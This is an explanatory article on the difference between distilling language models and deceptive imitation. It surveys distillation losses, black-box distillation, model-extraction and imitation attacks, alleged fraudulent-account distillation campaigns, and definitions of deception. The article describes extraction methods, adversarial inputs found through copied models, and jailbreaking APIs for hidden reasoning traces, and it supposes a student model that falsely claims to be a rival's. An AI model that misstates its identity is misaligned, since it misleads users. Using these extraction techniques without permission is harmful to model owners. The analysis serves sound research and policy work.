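# Distinguishing model distillation from deceptive imitation of language models

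## What is distillation, and what would make an imitation deceptive?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one does. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading AI laboratories routinely distil their own models for this purpose. A deceptive imitation is a model or service that leads someone to a false belief about which model they are dealing with, or where it came from. Some distilled models are deceptive imitations, but many are not, and a deceptive imitation can be made without any training. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how a language model produces text, because distillation in its original form works on the numbers a model uses to generate text.

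### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, as *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) sets out formally. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

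The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, read every logit and train the model further. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its existing weights. Some companies publish weights, as Alibaba has done for many Qwen models and Meta for Llama. Others sell access through an API (application programming interface), where the customer's program sends a prompt and the company's servers return an answer, usually as text only.

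### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to replace a large network, or a group of networks, with one small enough to serve many users. They observed that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how a model of a different shape could acquire that knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different network can learn. This mapping includes the probabilities the network assigns to wrong answers. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance it gives to a carrot.

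To bring such differences out, they used a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. The temperature is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and its vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0.

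| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| piano | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label would give the student only "Canberra". From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than piano. The column for temperature 2 adds no information about the teacher, since both columns come from the same logits, and the odds of Sydney over piano even shrink, from about 7 to 1 to under 3 to 1. But the higher temperature makes the wrong answers count more in training. For example, a student might get Canberra right but swap the other two, with logits 4, 0 and 2. Its error at temperature 1 is 0.20, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions. At temperature 2, after a scaling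 correction that the loss below includes, the error is 0.62, so the same mistake counts about three times as much. Real cases can be far more lopsided. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, probabilities so small that they barely affect training at temperature 1.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has two parts. In the notation of *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which applies the 2015 recipe to language models, it reads:

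$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{hard}}, p_s) + (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{(T)} \,\|\, p_s^{(T)}\big)$$

The first term, a cross-entropy, penalises the student's distribution $p_s$ for giving a low probability to the correct answer. The second penalises any gap between the teacher's distribution $p_t$ and the student's, both softened at temperature $T$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the first term than on the second. Softening scales the training signal by about $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ corrects for this so that changing the temperature doesn't also shift the balance. For text, the distributions are compared at each token position, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages over all positions. After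 training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the distillation images. The smaller network now made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because one internal number, its bias towards answering "3", was far too low. When they raised that number, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the correction by its effect on the test set, which makes the result look better than it should. Even so, the large network's probabilities for other digits had evidently carried much information about what a 3 looks like.

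### Distillation from text alone

All of this requires the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term white-box distillation for methods with access to these probabilities or to the teacher's internal states. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the standard white-box methods for language models also require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, because they compare the two models token by token.

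A company's API customers rarely get so much. Token probabilities were widely available in the early days of commercial APIs, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, recount. *SODA* (2026) treats text-only access as the practical reality for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude from outside. Distillation under that limit is black-box distillation. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, describes the procedure. The learner chooses prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, collects the teacher's responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and adjusts the student's trainable weights $\theta$ to minimise

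$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. Since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, each term splits into a sum, with one contribution for every token the teacher wrote. If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The teacher's probabilities for the tokens it did not write appear nowhere in the formula. The procedure is ordinary fine-tuning, with a model's answers where human-written examples might otherwise stand.

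The learner sees only the word that came out, not the rest of the table. It could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the Australian question a thousand times and counting the answers. It would see Canberra roughly 867 times, Sydney 117 times and piano 16 times. This doesn't work for long answers, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's probability a single output covers in machine translation. The output from the simplest search accounted on average for 1.3% of the probability on the German–English pair and 2.3% on Thai–English. Keeping five outputs per sentence raised the shares only to 2.8% and 3.8%.

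A student can still do well with such a small sample. In the same experiments, training on the teacher's finished translations worked better than matching its word probabilities for English to German, and about equally well for Thai to English. However, Kim and Rush could use the teacher's probabilities to search for its highest-scoring translation, while an API customer has to take whatever text the service returns.

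Longer outputs make up for part of the loss. According to Libon and colleagues, a reasoning trace, the intermediate text some models write before a final answer, is an especially rich training signal because it shows the student how to break a problem down. *SODA* describes a different training method, generative adversarial distillation, in which a second network scores the student's own responses during training, so the student learns from its own text as well as the teacher's.

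Black-box distillation can also work with a small dataset. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, cites a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

### Adaptation

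The Shanghai project distilled o1 by training on its answers, and adapted Qwen2.5-72B by continuing to train that model's own weights. Adaptation passes on much more than distillation does. An adapted model keeps the original's architecture and everything in the weights that the new training leaves alone. A distilled student receives only what the teacher's outputs on the chosen prompts convey, and it can have a quite different architecture. Adaptation also requires the weights themselves, or a service that will train them on the customer's behalf, whereas black-box distillation requires only answers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats unauthorised modification of an open model and unauthorised distillation as separate threats, and notes that distillation can reach closed models through their APIs.

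Hinton and colleagues used both distillation and adaptation in the paper that gave distillation its name. For a collection of 100 million images, they trained "specialist" networks on groups of easily confused categories. Each specialist was an adaptation of a general network, because its training started from that network's weights.

Today's developers usually combine distillation with reuse of existing weights, because a developer who wants a good student seldom starts from random weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists six smaller models that the company made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, for two or three passes, on 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got its initial weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its new training examples from R1. It can correctly be called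 a copy of either model, and DeepSeek disclosed both sources in its name.

### What makes an imitation deceptive

Researchers have no settled term for a model that passes for another. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) uses "model imitation" for what is essentially black-box distillation, and lists reasons for doing it that range from academic research to crime. Here, deceptive imitation means a model or service that resembles or stands in for another and that someone presents in a way meant to create a false belief about its identity or origin. The term is narrower than "model imitation" because it requires deception, and wider because it doesn't require distillation.

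Resemblance alone does not make an imitation deceptive under that definition, even when it fools people. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and had about 70 crowd workers compare the results with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the student models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks their training data did not heavily cover. They picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its factual accuracy, and raters without expertise or time to check could miss the errors. The raters were wrong about the models' quality, but nobody had misinformed them about the models' identity. The comparison was blind, and the researchers called their models imitations throughout. If a company had sold the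 same student under ChatGPT's name, identical text would have been part of a deceptive imitation.

The definition is wider than distillation because it does not require training a student model. In model substitution, for example, a provider answers requests with a cheaper model than the one it named to the customer. The provider has trained nothing, but the customer still has a false belief about which model is answering.

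The teacher's owner can be misled as well as the customer, either while the training data is being collected or afterwards. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is right, the laboratories misled Anthropic about who was using Claude, not about the identity of any model, so the accounts do not by themselves make the resulting students deceptive imitations. If a student's maker later denies where the training data came from, that is a false claim about the student's origin.

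A company can give evaluators, meaning anyone who tests or ranks models, a different model from the one it releases to the public. It can also claim to have built a model independently when much of the training data consisted of a rival model's answers. A model can also identify itself in conversation as another developer's, even if nobody planned it.

These matters get mixed together in practice. The French technology site Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* usefully distinguishes accusations of fraud from the training technique. Permission and honesty also need to be distinguished, because a developer can break a provider's terms and then name the teacher openly in a paper, while another can have every right to use a model and still sell it under a false name. In any given case, we therefore need to ask separately how the model was made (by distillation,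 adaptation, both, or neither), whether the owner of the teacher or of the original weights permitted it, and whether anyone was told something false, and if so, who and about what.

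## How do papers and companies confuse the two?

Papers, companies and legislators often confuse these questions, partly because two research fields gave different names to the same procedure. Researchers who wanted smaller models called it distillation. Security researchers, who worried about outsiders copying a commercial model through its API, called it model extraction, model stealing or an imitation attack. The security terms describe how someone treated the model's owner, but readers can easily take them to mean that the resulting model is a fake.

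### Extraction without a student

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Privacy*, credit the idea of a model extraction attack to earlier work, a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues. One of the methods in that paper needs no student and no training. It applies, for example, to logistic regression, a simple model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the sum into a probability. With one input $x$, a weight $w$ and a constant $b$, the probability $p$ that the service returns satisfies

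$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = wx + b.$$

Suppose an outsider sends $x = 0$ and gets back 0.269. The left-hand side is then −1, so $b = -1$. If $x = 1$ returns 0.731, the left-hand side is 1, so $w = 2$. Two queries are enough to recover the whole model, and a model with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries. For decision trees, the service's reply identified the endpoint each input had reached, which let the outsider work out the tree's structure.

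*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) classifies such results as exact extraction. Approximate extraction produces a model that behaves like the original. The copier may want accuracy (the copy performs as well as the original) or fidelity (the copy gives the same answers, including the mistakes). Extraction is a goal, and black-box distillation is one method of achieving the approximate kind.

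Model extraction need not be hostile. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), its first uses turned deep networks into decision trees to help explain how the networks worked. The papers it cites for this date from 2017, so these were probably not the first uses, but they do show that a researcher can extract a model to understand it.

### Definitions that contradict each other

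Xian and colleagues describe extraction as a special case of distillation, provided that the target is a deep network and the copier knows much about its structure and data. By contrast, *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) describes distillation as a special case of extraction, in which the copier can also use the teacher's training data, structure and internal activity. Both papers associate distillation with inside knowledge of the teacher.

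Other papers treat the two as related but distinct. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, say that a model thief, unlike someone distilling a model, doesn't know the teacher's training data and usually can't get the teacher's output probabilities. Neither difference holds throughout their paper. In one experiment the copy learned from the same source sentences as its target, and their examples of distillation include Kim and Rush's paper, where students learned well from finished translations alone. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, repeat both differences for search engines, yet describe their own copying of a black-box system as knowledge distillation.

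*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) concedes that the boundary between distillation and extraction can blur, but separates them by the labels available. Extraction normally has only hard labels (the winning answer), while distillation has soft labels (the probabilities of all the answers). In *CaBaGe* (2024), distillation typically means using access to the teacher's internals to train a small, efficient student, while extraction means trying to copy a model closely with few queries and only black-box access. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) notes that the model's owner usually does the distilling. *Robust Privacy* (2026) does not separate the two, and describes distillation as a technique that attackers have adapted for extraction.

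These definitions differ on two simple cases. In the first, a customer trains a small model on an API's text answers with the owner's permission. OpenAI, for example, offers business customers tools for distillation, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the second, an outsider without permission trains a model on token probabilities that an API returns. The table applies each definition strictly, although several include the word "usually" or "typically".

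| Source | Where the line falls | Permitted customer, text only | Unpermitted outsider, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Extraction counts as distillation if the copier knows the model's structure and data | Extraction | Extraction, unless the outsider knows the structure and data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distillation is extraction with inside knowledge | Extraction | Extraction |
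| Wallace and colleagues | Stealing means unknown training data and, usually, no probabilities | Stealing | Unclear, because the two signs conflict |
| *Reformulation is All You Need* | Hard labels or soft labels | Extraction | Distillation |
| *CaBaGe* | Type of access, and goal | Unclear, because access and goal conflict | Extraction |
| *Data-Free Model Extraction* | The owner usually distils | Extraction | Extraction |
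| *Robust Privacy* | Distillation is a method that extraction can use | Distillation | Distillation used for extraction |

Most of these definitions classify the permitted customer's copying as extraction, and both of Wallace and colleagues' signs of stealing fit a customer who has stolen nothing. The hard-label rule gets permission exactly backwards in these two cases. Under definitions based on access, the same copying also changes category when a company stops returning probabilities. *Robust Privacy*'s usage avoids these problems because it keeps "distillation" as the name of a method.

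A copier can also distill a model without querying it. For their main dataset, Gudibande and colleagues gathered ChatGPT answers that other people had already posted or published, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. They trained students on a teacher's outputs, but a definition of distillation that requires querying the teacher would exclude their work.

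None of the seven lines depends on whether anyone received false information about a model's identity. A paper can therefore show that someone extracted or stole a model, by its own definition, without offering any evidence of deceptive imitation.

### What "imitation" means in "imitation attack"

In the security papers, "imitation" means copying a model's behaviour, although the word sounds closer to impersonation than "distillation" does. Wallace and colleagues sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each of three commercial translation services (Google, Bing and Systran) and trained their own models on the German translations. On news text, each copy came within 0.6 points of its target on BLEU, a 100-point measure of the overlap in wording between two translations. The researchers estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

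They then used the copies to search for inputs that would make the real services fail. For example, changing "Save me it's over 100°F" to "102°F" made Google's service give the temperature as 22°C. The researchers could test privately on a copy that behaved much like Google's model, and they could look inside it. The resemblance mattered because errors found in one tended to carry over to the other, not because anyone had to believe that the copy was Google Translate.

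Liu and colleagues did the same to a system that ranks passages in search results. Their copy shared 77.2% of its top ten results with the target. They used the copy to write short snippets that raised a passage's position when added to it. The snippets lifted nearly 98% of passages ranked between 995 and 1,000, and moved nearly 40% of them into the top 100. The researchers deliberately made the snippets blend in with the surrounding text, which is deceptive, but the deception concerns the passage's relevance. They never passed the copied model off as anything else.

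By 2023 researchers were applying the term "imitation attack" to large language models. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) use it as a synonym for "model extraction attack". They trained medium-sized models on OpenAI's answers to programming tasks and report that the copies outperformed their targets by 10.33% on average. They also list a benefit for ordinary users, who could run a copy on their own machines and keep their code private. In the same year Gudibande and colleagues, including Eric Wallace and Dawn Song from the 2020 translation paper, dropped "attack" and wrote of "model imitation".

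### Attack, stealing and cloning

Training a student involves the same procedure whether or not the teacher's owner agrees, so words such as "attack" and "stealing" add a judgement that the procedure alone can't justify. Libon and colleagues define a distillation attack as querying a model and training a student on its outputs. Their definition doesn't mention false accounts or hidden identities, and taken literally it covers a customer who has permission. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on detecting distillation, uses the phrase "unauthorized distillation attacks", which at least makes clear that the objection is the lack of permission.

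"Stealing" has a similar history. Wallace and colleagues say they took the word from Tramèr's 2016 paper, and Zhang and colleagues say extraction is called stealing because it is unauthorised. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that a distiller works with answers the service returned and doesn't break into the developer's systems or download the weights or source code. He argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms. He thinks the more serious legal question is whether the distiller used false identities or got round access limits.

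The word "stealing" can also exaggerate how much of a copy's ability came from the victim. Zhang and colleagues copied an image classifier that was 78.4% accurate, using 10,000 queries for each copy. Copies of the same design reached 78.1% when they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, but 20.1% when they started from random weights. With that many queries, the classifier's answers alone gave a copy far less accuracy than the first result suggests. In another test, however, a copy without pre-training reached 77.8% with a million queries, against 84.5% for its target.

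*CaBaGe* calls the copies "clones", which suggests they are the same as the original. Researchers have to measure that similarity, because a student model can match its teacher's style closely and still get the facts wrong, as Gudibande and colleagues' student models did. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* uses the term "piracy model", which implies that the copy violates the owner's rights, something an accuracy score can't establish.

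### The several meanings of "adversarial distillation"

In 2026 policy groups began to use "adversarial distillation" for distillation by hostile outsiders. In machine learning, the phrase already meant training a student model to resist adversarial examples, with help from a teacher that already resists them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model fail, such as a slightly altered photograph that a network misclassifies. This older kind of distillation involves no unauthorized copying. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace it to work by Goldblum and colleagues in 2020, and Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, use the phrase in the same way.

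Lee and Chung's version for a task with two classes can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \tilde{p} - (1-q)\log(1-\tilde{p}).$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class on the original input, and $\tilde{p}$ is the probability that the student assigns to it on the altered input, which is the "adversary" in this work. Training alternates between finding the alteration that most degrades the student's predictions and adjusting the student to bring $\tilde{p}$ closer to $q$. Lee and Chung asked why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a worse student. They argue that a strong teacher can be confident about examples that a smaller student cannot learn to classify robustly, which pushes the student to memorise noise.

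*Lion: Adversarial Distillation of Proprietary Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "adversarial" in another sense, to describe a contest between a student model trained to match its teacher and a question-writer that looks for where the student is furthest behind. ChatGPT was the teacher, referee and question-writer, and the student was based on Meta's LLaMA. The student first trained on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT then scored both models' answers to a pool of instructions, and an instruction counted as hard if the student scored at least one point lower. Finally, ChatGPT wrote new instructions for the next round, half of them resembling the hard ones. After three rounds, the student had trained on 70,000 examples. A reader in 2026 could mistake the subtitle for an admission of wrongdoing.

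The newer sense of "adversarial distillation" also varies between sources. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts adversarial with authorised distillation, but it also calls one method an "adversarial training process" because a second network tries to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. CNAS limits the term to unauthorised extraction from American systems for a foreign adversary, or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. That definition excludes an American company that distils a rival's model for its own use, in breach of the rival's terms.

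### Lambert's objection to "distillation attack"

In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, called "distillation attack" a "horrible term" that would cast suspicion on a technique the whole field relies on. He accepts that some Chinese laboratories obtain material such as hidden reasoning traces by hacking APIs or jailbreaking them (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions). He thinks the wrong lies in these methods rather than in distillation, and that people should call them jailbreaking or abuse.

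Lambert's examples show that distillation is common. Nvidia distilled much of its Nemotron line from Chinese open-weight models, and Lambert's own team used both open and closed teachers for its Olmo models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first said that AI companies generally distil one another, and then, when pressed, answered "Partly." Lambert also describes a developer who uses GPT to create data for a small document-reading model, uses that model to produce a much larger dataset, and trains another model on the result, often from scratch. He asks whether the last model is "distilled from GPT". The field has no agreed answer, which matters a great deal if the term implies guilt. He fears that vague rules would make open-weight models too risky for academics and small companies to use.

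The strongest reply is that the covert campaigns need their own name, and that Lambert's alternatives don't provide one. "Jailbreaking" doesn't fit many of the prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully, which any customer might send. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. "Abuse" also covers spam and malware. "Fraudulent access" is closer, but resellers also use false accounts to serve ordinary customers, and Anthropic describes a network that mixed those customers' requests with distillation traffic. A name that singles out the campaigns has to include their purpose, which is to train another model.

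This reply shows that a name is needed, but it doesn't justify "distillation attack". Libon and colleagues' definition already applies that phrase to the technique itself, as Lambert feared. "Unauthorised distillation" uses separate words for the method and the objection, and a writer can add "covert" or "fraudulent" where the evidence supports it.

### Three separate errors

Lambert mainly worries about people mistaking a technique for wrongdoing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, addresses this error by stating that training within the owner's terms is "fundamentally distinct" from a model extraction attack. But its sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga, equated the two terms when he told a radio station, "It's called model extraction, or distillation," according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent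 theft of AI technology from US firms*. The station described the attacks as copying weights and architectures, and the bill's opening section also lists both among the things attackers acquire. A student model trained on a language model's text answers receives neither. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* treats "distillation attacks" and the bill's "model extraction attacks" as the same thing, and records that a House committee approved the bill 43–0.

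People also confuse breaching a provider's terms with deceiving users. Under the bill, unauthorised extraction qualifies as an attack if the person querying the model bypasses access controls, uses false credentials, or violates terms that forbid training on the outputs. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticises this definition as too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. None of the three conditions concerns what the student model's developer tells its users. Jiang and colleagues, for example, named ChatGPT as Lion's teacher in the first lines of their paper, so readers knew where the model's training came from, even if that training breached OpenAI's terms.

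The remaining error is treating similarity as proof of copying. Wallace and colleagues compared two German–English translation models trained separately on the same data, from different random starting points. Neither had copied the other, yet their translations had a BLEU score of 62.1 against each other. Actual copies scored up to about 70 against their targets, but one with a different design, trained on different sentences, scored only 63.2, barely above the independent pair. The shared training data probably made the independent pair more alike than two rivals' models would be, so 62.1 isn't a universal baseline. Still, a similarity score is weak evidence of copying unless someone has measured how similar independent models are.

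The same problem affects judgements about what a model is good at. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming tests and lag on abstract puzzles, a pattern that distillation might produce. CNAS, which argues for strong action against distillation campaigns, acknowledges that the pattern fits equally well with developers putting limited resources into commercially useful skills. *Poster* treats whether a model was distilled as a question to test, which it calls "distillation inference".

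Even proof of distillation may not identify the original teacher. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now distil strong open-weight models without using Claude or GPT. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. A student model could therefore pick up some of Claude's habits even if its maker never prompted Claude.

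## Can intent or permission separate them?

People who want to separate acceptable distillation from the objectionable kind usually ask what the copier intended, whether the teacher model's owner agreed, or both. We can learn from the answers how the copier dealt with the owner, but much less about whether the finished model will deceive anyone, because a copier can want a capability without wanting to mislead, and an owner who consents to training has not approved how the model is later advertised.

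### How the definitions use intent and permission

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute to eleven types of attack, use intent and legitimacy to distinguish model extraction from ordinary distillation. They otherwise sort attacks by technical method, and they criticise the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for sorting partly by the attacker's objective, which leads NIST to list model poisoning under three separate codes. But extraction and distillation use the same procedure, so method alone cannot separate them.

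The Frontier Model Forum puts more weight on permission. It describes authorised distillation as taking place within a company, or with an open model whose licence allows it. Read strictly, this excludes paying customers of a closed model, although the Forum also accepts that developers may authorise distillation in select cases. It describes adversarial distillation more loosely, as malicious distillation that "often" involves covert or indirect access and "often" breaks the developer's terms. Since neither of those features is essential, "malicious" is the only defining term left. The Forum lists five common methods, including having a strong model generate training data, and says that people can use all of them for benign reasons.

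Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for campaigns that are secret, industrial in scale, intended to copy one model's abilities into another, and carried out without the owner's permission. Anthropic adds that fraud, such as opening accounts with stolen credit cards, typically makes these campaigns possible, but the definition doesn't require it. A student who openly trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers may break Anthropic's terms, but that isn't illicit distillation in this sense.

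The White House uses a similar combination. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Defense One (2026) quotes its phrase "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", and Sokhansanj notes that Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios complained that the campaigns let foreign companies release products at lower cost that perform comparably to the originals on selected benchmarks but do not fully match them. A buyer who relied on those benchmarks would overrate the product, even if its maker published accurate scores and said nothing false about the model's origin.

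In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford distinguishes attacks from legitimate distillation by intent alone. He notes that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer their customers official ways to distil, but writes that "the difference is intent" because an attack aims to reproduce frontier capabilities in a rival model. Ordinary competitors can have the same aim. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, so a company can build a rival from R1's answers with that intent and with DeepSeek's permission. A researcher can also break a provider's terms without wanting to compete with anyone.

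Some writers include misconduct in the definition of distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, defines it as a process that uses false accounts, which would mean that Anthropic does not distil its own models. Legislators haven't settled on a definition either. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, two members of the House introduced a bill in October 2026 that would have NIST and industry define "AI distillation attack".

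### Gaining a capability and creating a false belief

These definitions conflate the intention to gain a capability with the intention to make someone believe a falsehood. A laboratory that opens accounts under invented names has both, but it deceives the provider only to get the teacher's answers. It decides separately what to tell its own customers about the student later. A reseller that secretly answers requests with a cheaper model intends to mislead its customers but gains no new capability.

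One of Anthropic's allegations shows how easily the intentions get confused. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, does not disclose its owner, and probably exists to collect exchanges for training. If that is right, customers may be wrong about who owns the service and what happens to their conversations, but they are still getting answers from the American models they asked for. The arrangement would then involve concealment and probably distillation, but so far no deceptive imitation.

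Whether a maker has deceived anyone also depends on how deception is defined. James Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* discusses a traditional definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, a seller whose false claim convinces nobody has only tried to deceive, and a seller who repeats a supplier's false claim in good faith has misled customers without deceiving them. Mahon notes that some philosophers disagree and think people can deceive by mistake.

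Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues define deception differently in their survey *AI Deception* (2024), as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. To avoid the question of whether an AI system literally has beliefs and intentions, they look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to mislead people. The definition still includes an outcome, but it doesn't require anyone to have planned to create the false belief.

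Park and colleagues had AI systems in mind, but their definition can also be applied to a model's maker, where it sometimes gives a different answer from the traditional one. Suppose a company trains a student on a rival's answers, and the student tells users that it is the rival's model. If the company trained it to say so to attract customers, the company has deceived them under both definitions. If the company never noticed what the student was saying, it has not deceived anyone under the traditional definition. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the pattern of false claims is present, but it is hard to name an outcome that the company was pursuing through it.

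The accounts can lead to different conclusions when the company learns of the error and leaves it alone because the confusion helps sales. Under Park and colleagues' definition, this is fairly clearly deception, because a regular pattern of false statements now serves a commercial end. Under the traditional account, it is deception only if the company's inaction amounts to intentionally causing the belief, and an outsider would probably need internal messages to show that. The evidence needed under the looser definition is much easier to get, since anyone can ask the model the same question a thousand times.

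A company may also publish a model without mentioning its teacher. Readers then lack a true belief about the model's origin, but they don't necessarily hold a false one. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that preventing someone from acquiring a true belief can be deception, while others think it only keeps the person ignorant. The case is easier to judge if the company describes the model as independently developed, because that claim can be false.

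American consumer law is closer to the looser account. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the Commission does not have to prove intent. Deceptive imitation, as defined at the start, follows the stricter account because it requires intent. The term therefore excludes honest mistakes, even when they mislead users just as badly. In those cases it is more accurate to say only that the model misstates its identity.

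### What permission leaves open

Stanford University's Alpaca model shows that an owner's restrictions are poor evidence of a maker's honesty. A Stanford group made it in March 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison by team members, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89.

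In its announcement, the group named both models at the outset and explained that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason the group restricted Alpaca to non-commercial academic use. Whether the group broke those terms depends on whether an academic model competes with OpenAI, which is debatable. But nobody who read the announcement could have been misled about Alpaca's origin, however close the blind comparison was.

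A company can have permission to distill a model and still make false claims about the result. For example, it could pay for OpenAI's distillation tools, follow the terms, and train a small model to answer customers' questions. If its sales team then advertised the model as trained entirely on the company's own data, it would be telling buyers something false, even though OpenAI had allowed the training.

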